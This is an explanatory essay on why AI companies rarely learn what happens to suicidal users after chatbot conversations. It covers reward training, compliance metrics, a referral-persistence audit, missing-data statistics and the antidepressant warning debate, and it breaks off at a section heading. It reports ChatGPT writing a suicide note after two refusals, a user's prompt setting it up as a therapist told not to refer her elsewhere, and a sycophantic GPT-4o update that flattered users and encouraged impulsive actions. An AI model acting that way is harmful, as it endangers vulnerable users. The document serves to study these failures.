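# Learning good AI behavior when the worst outcomes are never observed

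## What an AI company learns after a conversation about suicide

Companies that run AI chatbots train them on judgments of whether their replies are accurate, safe and liked by users. For most requests, those judgments are a fair guide to whether the reply helped. Conversations about suicide are harder because what happens to the user afterwards matters most, and the company rarely finds out. This *outcome* may be recovery, a suicide attempt or death, and it sometimes comes months later. The company still has to decide how the chatbot should respond, without the information that would show whether its decision was right.

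Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Months later, while visiting the family, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Much of it was about recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist named Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. According to WKBW, a Buffalo television station, her prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to mental health professionals or other outside resources. ChatGPT still suggested professional help and 988, the call and text number for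 the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line.

A stored record of this kind, a *log*, is enough to establish some failures. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg, then wrote one on the third request, which a reader can call wrong without knowing anything else. But the log is not enough to establish what effect suggesting 988 had. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points. Reiley also believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in the people around her, and might be alive. She may be right, but the log contains only the replies ChatGPT gave, so it can't show what would have happened under different ones. The public can connect the log to Rottenberg's death only because a friend opened a laptop and Reiley, a journalist,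 decided to write about what was on it.

### How a chatbot learns from scores

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that a developer first trains on a large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each response, and the developer updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Many such rounds produce a *response policy*, the rule that determines how likely each reply is in each situation. Here, the policy is the trained model itself.

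The ratings can come from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from people or other models that grade a reply against a *rubric*. A rubric is a written scoring guide that might add points for asking about the user's safety and subtract them for supplying dangerous information. A company can also train a separate reward model on past human judgments to predict what score a rater would give a new reply. This lets training run faster than any group of human raters could score replies.

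An example with invented numbers shows how the update works. A user has just declined a crisis line, and the model drafts four replies. The first asks about the user's safety and recommends the line again, and scores 0.9. The second only repeats the recommendation and scores 0.7. The third offers to keep talking, without a recommendation, and scores 0.5. The fourth changes the subject and scores 0.1. A common form of the method subtracts the average score, 0.55, from each reply's score, which gives +0.35, +0.15, −0.05 and −0.45. The update makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, and larger differences have stronger effects. After enough rounds, the model will usually repeat the recommendation. If the scorer had given the third reply 0.9 and the first 0.5, the model would usually leave the recommendation out.

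In symbols, training looks for the response policy π with the highest average score,

J(π) = E[ r(x, a) ],

where x is the situation, a is a reply that the policy produces in it, and r is the score. For a user at risk, the quantity of interest is

V(π) = E[ Y(x, a) ],

where Y(x, a) is the outcome that would follow if the user received reply a. Y might equal 1 if the user is alive a year later and has not attempted suicide, and 0 otherwise. Every step of training can work as intended and raise J while V stays flat or falls. This happens when r favors replies that do less for users than the alternatives.

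Training could therefore use the outcome only at the scoring step, either as the score itself or to check whether the scorer ranks replies correctly. Companies ordinarily do neither. No user sees the drafts a model writes during training, so those drafts have no outcome to record. When a reply does reach a user, the company sees a click, another message or no response.

OpenAI saw what can go wrong when the scores favor the wrong thing in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behavior. Before release, the model had done well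 on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The problem was visible in the model's replies within a weekend. If a policy slightly raised the number of suicide attempts among users in crisis while sounding warm and sensible, the replies would not reveal the harm.

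Reading more conversations only partly helps. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' real prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. The standfirst of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Automated review removes the limit on volume. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations, diagnose faults in the replies and record the "perceived impact on the user". The judges infer that impact from the conversation. If a user writes that they feel better and closes the app, neither a human reader nor an AI judge can tell from the conversation what happens to the user afterwards.

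### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. MPR News calculates that this comes to more than 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million weekly users. The estimate is rough because these conversations are such a small share of the total that a detector sensitive enough to catch a useful fraction of them will also raise some false alarms. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method can shift the result considerably.

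The company's main claim of progress in the same post is that an update to its GPT-5 model made replies that fell short of desired behavior 65 to 80% less frequent across several areas of mental health, including a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm. "Desired behavior" means complying with OpenAI's own taxonomies, which are detailed guides describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI wrote these guides and had outside mental health experts review them. The figures therefore measure how much less often ChatGPT departed from the guides, and they don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

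The figure is also relative, and OpenAI gives no starting rate for live traffic, so nobody outside the company can work out how many replies still fall short. OpenAI's test results are more informative. Automated graders checked replies to more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models tend to fail at them. They found 91% of the new model's replies compliant, against 77% for the previous version of GPT-5, so the failure rate fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesired answers in this area, although they agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of ratings across the areas they judged.

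The figures are still useful. A chatbot that gives out dangerous information less often is very probably safer, and clinicians' views about good replies draw on long experience with patients. Compliance with a guideline is strong evidence of benefit when the guideline forbids something plainly harmful, but much weaker evidence when it prescribes one of several reasonable ways to talk to a person in distress.

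Later announcements use the same kind of measure. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports results for scenarios where the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long single conversations, and by 39% where the warning signs were in separate conversations. The second gain used "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that are kept for a limited time. These tests address a real weakness, since a request can look harmless until one knows what the user wrote last week. They measure how often the model gave the intended safe response to a simulated user at risk.

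### When the user declines help

Companies' models do not even share an intended response to one common situation, in which a suicidal user turns down the suggestion to seek help elsewhere. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in 2,550 scripted conversations, run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had developed, at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and thoughts with some intent to act. Each chatbot had ten conversations per statement, or 150 in total.

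After a chatbot recommended contacting a person or service outside the conversation, the scripted user declined with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the next reply recommended outside help again, the user declined again, up to ten times. The researchers defined a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals after which it still recommended help. The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the earlier subject unprompted.

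Every one of the 2,550 conversations contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. The user's apparent danger accounted for much less of the variation than the choice of chatbot did. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user stated an intent to die by suicide than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less, and in OpenAI's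 two model lines persistence fell by about half.

The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral to outside help, but they still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help almost without limit, yet asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also highly persistent, asked in 90.7% of its replies. Chatbots that gave up on referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, contrary to gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to connect a suicidal person with help. That training would next suggest asking what was keeping the user from seeking help, but only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked this.

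The audit has limits that could affect its exact numbers. The script refused in the same words every time, whereas real people explain themselves, soften or change their minds. The researchers also tested the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. These details can't fully explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.01 and 9.94, and even a perfect audit wouldn't settle the underlying question. Nepal and colleagues write that "it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be". They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they also consider repetition alone inadequate.

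When a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts and declined a referral, a chatbot can keep recommending outside help, or it can stop recommending it and continue the conversation. The case for repeating the recommendation is that a refusal is often not final, that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, and that a chatbot cannot visit, examine or stay with anyone. The case for stopping is that a user who has said no and hears the same suggestion five more times may close the app. For someone who, like Rottenberg, has told nobody else, that could end the only conversation in which the subject comes up. Both arguments are plausible, and each may be true of different users. Choosing between the policies for a given group would require knowing how many people under each went on to get help, attempt suicide or die, and tests with scripted users cannot provide that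 information.

Compliance figures cannot settle the choice either. A company whose rubric rewards a referral in every reply would train its model toward the top of the audit's range, and one whose rubric penalizes repetition would train toward the bottom. Both could truthfully report that their chatbots follow their guidelines more than 95% of the time. Similarly, the decline in persistence from one version to the next may reflect either better judgment about when to stop or a loss of caution, and Nepal and colleagues say their data cannot explain it.

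### How few studies have followed users

Research on chatbots and suicide has grown quickly, and most of it grades chatbots' replies. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, searched six databases for work from January 2020 to December 2025 and found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited chatbots' responses to disclosures of risk. Across the papers, chatbots generally did well on empathy and validation but badly at assessing risk and recognizing it when a user only hinted. They also often took several turns to offer a referral. The finding about slow referrals already looks dated for explicit disclosures, given the 99.7% that Nepal and colleagues found in September 2026. This change shows how fast a model can improve on behavior its developers can see and score. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow people in real-world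 or clinical settings and measure their short- and long-term clinical outcomes.

A second review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), used narrower criteria and included only 11 studies. Most tested chatbots on written case descriptions, on standard questions or in app evaluations. The largest collected 9,000 responses by asking three chatbots each of 30 questions 100 times. Only one study was a completed randomized trial, a pilot of Jaspr Health, a system for emergency department patients. The benefit the review reports from it is better delivery of evidence-based care. Another study surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. This evidence from real users deserves some weight, but it comes from a single survey with no comparison group, which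 the reviewers rated as a high concern for bias and which could not include anyone who had died.

Lawmakers have also mostly regulated the visible part. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what should happen after a refusal.

The companies recognize the gap. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI developers together with researchers and civil society groups, held a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people who had lived through suicidal crises. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* draws on what company representatives said there and on the organization's own analysis. It lists challenges across the industry, including "evaluating outcomes that actually matter", understanding why some responses work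 and others do not, and handing users over to human care when they would rather talk to the AI. Companies cannot easily make up for the missing outcomes by assessing a user's risk from the conversation, because, according to the report, such assessments have little power to predict suicide or self-harm.

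## Outcomes that are missing, late or seen only when things go wrong

A company's records can be inaccurate or incomplete in several ways, and more data fixes only some of them. The mildest problem is *noisy feedback*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital records whether each discharged patient attempts suicide within a year, but its clerks enter 5% of the results the wrong way round. If 4% of patients make an attempt, the records will show 8.6%, because most patients make no attempt and so the errors add far more attempts than they remove. Anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the true rate from the records, and the estimate becomes more precise with more patients.

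With *delayed feedback*, the outcome becomes known long after the reply it concerns. With a *censored outcome*, observation stops before the outcome is known. A researcher who follows patients for six months may know that a patient made no attempt in that time, but not whether they made one in the seventh month. Censoring causes little bias when the stopping point is unrelated to the patient's condition, as when a study closes on a fixed date, but a lot when patients drop out because they are getting worse.

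*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded for only some cases, with earlier decisions or events determining which. The classic example is bail, where the outcome of interest is whether a defendant would return to court without committing another crime if released (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*). The court learns this only for defendants whom a judge releases.

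If judges released defendants at random, the released defendants would resemble the detained ones, and their outcomes would be a fair guide to everyone's. But judges respond to things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, so two people with identical files can differ in both their chance of release and their chance of reoffending. Outcomes are then *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance that an outcome is recorded depends on the outcome itself, even after accounting for everything else known.

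These categories can overlap. For example, a chatbot user discloses suicidal thoughts, declines a crisis line and never writes again. Her outcome is censored at her last message, and it is probably also missing not at random. She may have stopped writing because she died, was hospitalized, recovered or switched to a rival app.

Another user stops writing and returns after a month. His return gives the company delayed feedback that he survived the month, and perhaps more if he mentions a therapist or an emergency room. His outcomes for the rest of the year are still censored. His return is also a selective label, because only living users come back. A company that learned only from returning users would never record a death, whichever reply it used.

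The third user dies, and her family finds the conversations and speaks to a reporter, as happened after Sophie Rottenberg's death. This outcome is recorded late and selectively. It is an extreme case of data missing not at random, because there would have been no story if she had recovered.

A court can learn more about a type of defendant by releasing a few of them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyzes a decision-maker that learns only from the people it accepts and values early rewards more than later ones. In that model, the best policy is to accept people until the estimated success rate falls below a threshold and then reject everyone, so the estimate never changes again. Accepting some people at random would continue to provide information. The same approach would not work for a chatbot company, because trying a reply does not reveal its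 outcome.

### Why more logs do not help

More conversations reduce chance error in what a company already measures, but the company is still measuring the same thing. In the bail setting, Chen and colleagues note that as the data grow, a model's error rate among released defendants approaches the true rate for that group. That rate can be far from the error rate among all defendants, and a larger sample doesn't remove the difference.

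Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as a lender with two types of applicant. Nine tenths of applicants are of one type and one tenth are of the other, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, which ranges from zero to some maximum. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it for the common type. Judged on every applicant's outcome, the best setting is zero, at which the lender approves everybody. But if the lender starts anywhere above zero, it approves only the rare type, sees all of them repay, and on retraining moves the setting to its maximum, as far as possible from the best one. New data doesn't correct the error, because it still covers only the rare type, who all repay.

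Two possible worlds illustrate the difficulty for the chatbot. Suppose a company randomly assigns each of 2,000 users who have declined outside help to one of two replies. Reply A recommends outside help again, and Reply B stops recommending it and continues the conversation. The company later traces some of these users. All the numbers are invented, and the attempt rates are probably higher than a real service would see.

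| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Traced after a year | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts among traced users | 10 | 12 |
| World 1: attempts among untraced users | 16 of 800 | 70 of 700 |
| World 1: true attempt rate | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| World 2: attempts among untraced users | 80 of 800 | 14 of 700 |
| World 2: true attempt rate | 9.0% | 2.6% |

In World 1, most people who leave after Reply A have taken the advice and found help, while many who leave after Reply B had nobody else to turn to and got worse. In World 2, Reply A drives away people who needed to talk, while most who leave after Reply B do so because they feel better. The company's log is identical in both worlds, even though Reply A is better in World 1 and Reply B is better in World 2.

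Any learning method takes the log as its input, and the log is the same in both worlds, so the method must choose Reply A with the same probability p in each. It is then wrong with probability 1 − p in World 1 and p in World 2. At least one of these is one half or more, so in the less favorable world the method does no better than a coin toss. Multiplying every number in the table by a thousand does not change this. Neither does random assignment, which makes the two groups of users alike at the start but cannot reveal what happened to those who disappeared.

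A similar argument applies to AI agents. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) studies the file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. Transcripts show whether the agent followed an instruction in the file, but a missing instruction becomes visible only when its absence causes a failure. The paper proves that a rule for deleting instructions based only on how often the agent obeys them will make the same decisions whether those instructions are valuable or worthless, and can remove the helpful ones. A chatbot company would make an equivalent mistake if it dropped a recommendation because users usually decline it, without knowing what it did for the few who later acted on it.

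### Worst-case bounds

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would pin it down to one value. The attempt rate under each reply is not identified here, but the data still exclude some values. The economist Charles Manski developed the standard way of finding out which ones. Let H equal 1 if a user attempts suicide within the year and 0 otherwise, and let Z equal 1 if the company traces the user. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

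P(H = 1) = P(H = 1 | Z = 1) · P(Z = 1) + P(H = 1 | Z = 0) · P(Z = 0).

The data supply everything on the right except P(H = 1 | Z = 0), the attempt rate among untraced users. As a probability, it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the lowest and highest possible values, or *bounds*:

P(H = 1, Z = 1) ≤ P(H = 1) ≤ P(H = 1, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0).

For Reply A, the 10 known attempts among 1,000 users give a lower bound of 1%. If all 800 untraced users also made an attempt, the rate would be 81%. For Reply B, the 12 known attempts give a lower bound of 1.2%, and adding the 700 untraced users gives an upper bound of 71.2%. Each range is as wide as the share of users the company could not trace, 80 percentage points for A and 70 for B, and would be equally wide with a million users if the same share were untraced. These ranges do not include sampling error, which adds further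 uncertainty.

These bounds are wide because the log contains too little to narrow them. When few outcomes are missing, bounds can be narrow enough to show which option is better. If the company had traced 900 of the users who received A and found 90 attempts, and 950 of those who received B and found 19, the ranges would be 9 to 19% and 1.9 to 6.9%, and B would be better whatever had happened to the untraced users. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, derive a similar result for algorithms that predict, for example, who will reoffend. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they show when the data are enough to conclude that an existing algorithm is not the best available, and they construct an alternative that does better under every possible pattern of missing outcomes.

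Narrowing the bounds requires assumptions about the people the company did not see. The strongest is that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among users with the same recorded features, traced and untraced people fare equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that in their setting this assumption reduces the range to a single value. If all the users in the example had the same recorded features, the attempt rates would be 5% for A and 4% for B, so B would be judged better. Many analysts make this assumption without mentioning it when they leave out the people with no outcome. It is hard to believe for suicide, since death is one reason people fall silent, and the company cannot test it using the log.

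A weaker assumption is that the rate of suicide attempts has an upper limit. Suppose other research had shown that no more than 10% of people in this situation attempt suicide within a year, and that this limit also held for the untraced users. The upper bound would fall from 81% to 9% for A and from 71.2% to 8.2% for B. These bounds still don't rank the replies, because both worlds in the table are consistent with the limit. Valdrighi and colleagues build their method on such limits. They start with an interval for each person's probability of a given outcome and train the model against the worst case within it. An interval of 0 to 1 is always available but useless. Narrower intervals keep their model closer to the one that full information would produce.

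One could also assume that the attempt rate among untraced users is between half and three times the rate among traced users, which gives a range of 3 to 13% for A and 2.6 to 9.6% for B. Or one could assume that untraced users do at least as badly as traced ones, which raises the lower bounds to 5% and 4% and does not change the upper bounds. Clinicians might find this second assumption plausible, but it would be wrong if most people stop writing because they have recovered.

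Chance variation in whose outcomes get recorded can help too. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 20% of all defendants who come before this judge are released and reoffend. Any of the 10% who are detained might also have reoffended if released, so the true rate is between 20 and 30%. A strict judge releases 50%, and 10% of all this judge's defendants are released and reoffend, so the true rate is between 10 and 60%. Since the two judges see similar people, the true rate must lie in both ranges, and the lenient judge's records narrow the range for the strict judge's defendants to 20 to 30%.

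Chen and colleagues extend bounds of this kind to many judges and several types of outcome. They also give the condition for an exact answer. Here that answer would be the difference in recorded reoffending divided by the difference in release rates, or 10/40 = 25%. The condition is that, among defendants with the same information on file, the judges' disagreement about whom to release is unrelated to the defendants' risk. They call the assumptions behind exact answers overly strong, understandably, since judges are trying to detain the risky defendants.

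A chatbot company could imitate the lenient judge by choosing some users at random and trying harder to find out what happened to them. The method works only if the extra effort changes nothing except how much the company learns, but a phone call may well change what happens to a suicidal person.

### When the news arrives late

A company learns of some outcomes late, through a returning user, a relative or a lawyer's letter. If it counts a reply as harmless until it hears otherwise, replies will look safer than they are, especially new ones, because reports of harm have had less time to arrive.

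Suppose that Reply A has been in use for a year and Reply B for a month, that each has had 1,000 users, and that 40 in each group attempted suicide within days of the conversation. Suppose also that the company hears of a quarter of attempts within a month and of all of them within a year. It will count 40 attempts for A and 10 for B. The replies are equally dangerous, but B looks four times safer. A model trained on these counts would drift toward whatever the company introduced last, and the bad news about each new reply would arrive after the next update. (The numbers are invented.)

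The correction is to model the delay together with the harm. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, treat each case as two waiting times, one until the event and another from the event until the report. The probability that no report has arrived by time y is then

S(y) = S₁(y) + ∫₀ʸ f₁(t) S₂(y − t) dt.

Here S₁(y) is the probability that the event has not happened by y. The integral covers cases where the event has happened but has not been reported. In it, f₁(t) is the probability density of an event at time t, and S₂(y − t) is the probability that its report takes longer than the time remaining. Shikuri and Fujisawa fit both waiting times at once, so a case with no report counts as a mixture of "nothing happened" and "something happened but has not been reported". In the example, a company that knew a quarter of reports arrive in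 the first month would divide B's 10 reports by 0.25 and get the correct 40.

The system has to learn what share of attempts has been reported so far. After only a month, 10 reports could mean 10 attempts that were all reported promptly, or 100 attempts of which one in ten has been reported. Shikuri and Fujisawa show that a short observation window makes it hard to tell such explanations apart, and they estimate part of the answer from an older group that researchers have followed for longer. This works only if that part is the same in both groups. Sudden press interest in chatbots, for instance, could speed up reporting and make a newer reply look more dangerous than an older one.

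These models also assume that every outcome is eventually reported. If only one attempt in five is ever reported to the company, waiting and modeling will recover only that fifth. The rest are missing rather than late, and the only general limits on them are the wide bounds from the previous section. For users of a general-purpose chatbot, most outcomes are probably missing.

### What lawsuits and press reports can show

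Much of what the public knows about deaths after chatbot conversations comes from families who found the logs, and from the reporters and lawyers they spoke to. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, that described 36 separate cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, and psychiatric hospitalization in 12. Where the articles described evidence, it was mostly chat logs or screenshots (34 of 61), and police or medical documents appeared once.

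Such cases are good evidence of how harm may occur, as Rottenberg's log was. A lawsuit can also reveal internal documents that a company would never publish. A developer who sees a dangerous reply in one log can reproduce it, test for it and train against it without knowing how common it is.

The 36 cases do not give a rate. Chung and colleagues point out that they have no count of users or conversations to divide by, so their percentages describe news coverage. At an assumed rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Against that total, a few dozen cases cannot show whether the chatbot causes thousands of deaths or prevents thousands.

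They also don't establish a cause. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, an opinion piece on a technology news site, argues that the lawsuits assume far more knowledge about why people kill themselves than experts have. It cites a review in which about half of those who died had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. It also notes that companies settle many of the suits, so no court tests the claim in those cases. The argument is right about individual deaths, because nobody can rerun the conversation with a different reply. But it doesn't show that the chatbots are harmless, because if psychiatrists cannot say what prompts a suicide attempt, they also cannot rule out a chatbot's encouragement.

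Deaths are also far more visible than averted deaths. Suppose a new response policy prevents 100 suicides a year and causes 20. Some of the 20 families may find a chat log and call a lawyer. Most of the 100 survivors will never know that they would have died after a different reply. A complete count of deaths would show the net fall of 80, but press reports cover a small fraction of deaths, and that fraction changes with public attention too much for the fall to be noticeable. A company that relied on headlines could therefore withdraw the better policy. It would probably also come to prefer replies that look defensible in print, since a death after a standard referral is less newsworthy than one after a warm conversation with no referral.

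### The warnings on antidepressants for young people

The US warnings on antidepressants for young people were a test of this asymmetry. The drugs might provoke suicidal behavior, but a warning might lead to deaths by keeping patients away from a treatment that helps.

The British television program *Panorama* broadcast documentaries in 2002 and 2003 about people who had become suicidal on paroxetine, an antidepressant. According to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*, a study of side-effect databases, reports linking such drugs to suicidality rose in both the US and the UK before regulators issued their warnings. Nobody could tell from the reports alone whether the drugs were doing more harm, doctors were prescribing them more often, or people were paying more attention to the problem.

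Regulators had better evidence, from randomized trials. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how experts at Columbia University reclassified the reports from 23 trials in young people without knowing who had received an antidepressant. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behavior were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided on a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, and it later extended the warning to young adults. No participant in the youth trials died by suicide, so even here the worst outcome went unobserved. Most trials had excluded actively suicidal patients, though, and participants saw clinicians often.

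Critics believe that the warning caused more deaths among young people than it prevented. In *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Khan, Arora and Prasad argue that doctors stopped diagnosing depression and prescribing for it because they feared lawsuits. The suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, and they count 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. They want the FDA to remove the boxed warning.

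*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) provides more careful support. It reviews 11 studies, chosen from 34 because their designs met criteria for reducing bias. The one study that checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA had intended, found no increase. Several found that mental health care declined, by 20 to 40% according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs then rose markedly.

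Three defenders of the warning, two of whom had worked on the FDA's analysis of adult trials, replied to Khan's group in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation. They object first to the group's description of the trial data as statistically insignificant, and on this point they are clearly right. The published analysis of the youth trials found a relative risk of 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. In trials covering 99,231 adults, those under 25 had 2.3 times the odds of a suicide attempt on the drugs, while the effect was neutral in middle age and protective from age 65.

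The defenders' strongest evidence against the claim of extra deaths is the timing. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, when prescribing to young people fell by 20%, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 29% among boys of that age. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, and the steep rise in girls' suicides began in 2013–2014, while prescriptions were climbing. The defenders add that only about 30% of people who die by suicide had contact with mental health services in the year before, which limits how many deaths any change in prescribing could cause.

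Earlier studies on the critics' side have weaknesses. A much-cited 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in youth suicide between 2003 and 2004, but the boxed warning came only in October 2004. Spielmans and colleagues also fault a 2014 study by Lu and colleagues for using poisoning with psychiatric drugs to measure suicide attempts. Lu's group had cited validation work, but two of the researchers behind that work objected that the measure misses 60% of attempts and that a third of the poisonings it counts were not attempts. The review by Soumerai's group includes the same kind of measure.

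The argument over Europe is close to the example of two worlds with identical logs. European labels advise against treating depression in under-18s with these drugs, and youth suicide there fell between 2011 and 2022. The defenders in *Regulation* take this to mean that stricter warnings do not raise suicide. Khan's group replies in *Barriers to Care Remain*, also from the Cato Institute, that European labels list the warning among ordinary precautions and leave doctors their discretion, so the same figures show what happens without a boxed warning. Both sides accept the trend but disagree about what would have happened under the other label, which death records cannot show.

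The trials justify telling doctors and families that these drugs can provoke suicidal thoughts and behavior in some young people. The claim that the warning caused thousands of deaths is much weaker, mainly because of the timing, though the warning may have done smaller harm to patients who went untreated. The defenders say that population trends can test whether a proposed explanation fits but cannot prove a cause. Goodman and Storch (2020), one of whom chaired the FDA committee behind the warning, also describe the data on its effects as mostly correlational.

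Studies that follow individual patients address the question more directly because they connect a treatment with what happened to the same person. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that such studies suggest antidepressants protect adults and do not increase completed suicide among young people. This is consistent with the trials, which found more suicidal thinking and behavior in young people but recorded no suicides among them. Regulators are still adding to their warnings. In October 2026, the UK's medicines regulator announced new safety information for patients after a review that involved patients, families and independent experts (MHRA, 2026).

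In more than twenty years of argument, researchers have been able to draw on placebo-controlled trials, national prescription figures and death certificates. A company that changes how often its chatbot recommends outside help, perhaps because of a reported death, usually has only its own logs and later news reports to judge the effect.

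## How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

Suicide is rare, so it would be hard to study even if a company could trace every user. A dangerous reply may cause no deaths among the first few thousand people who receive it, and chance can hide a real difference between two response policies. The number of users a company needs to detect such a difference depends mostly on how many deaths it would hear about.

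### When nobody has died yet

Surgeons have faced the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

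These limits come from the *rule of three*, which the Canadian statistician Hanley described in 1983. Suppose each of n users independently has a probability p of dying by suicide within a year. The chance that none of them dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the risk were above the limit, at least one death would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30. For 10,000 users and no deaths, the limit is 30 per 100,000, about twice the 2022 US suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 that Elbarbary and colleagues cite.

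The rule assumes that the company would have noticed a death. If it notices only a fraction d of deaths, the chance that a given user dies and the company finds out is pd. The rule then limits pd to 3/n, which gives

p ≈ 3/(nd).

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 2%. The limit for 10,000 users then rises from 30 to 1,500 per 100,000, and the company knows no more than if it had followed 200 users closely. If it doesn't know d, it cannot calculate a limit. With a very large number of users, a record of no deaths mainly shows that the record is incomplete, since some users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does.

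### Detecting an improvement

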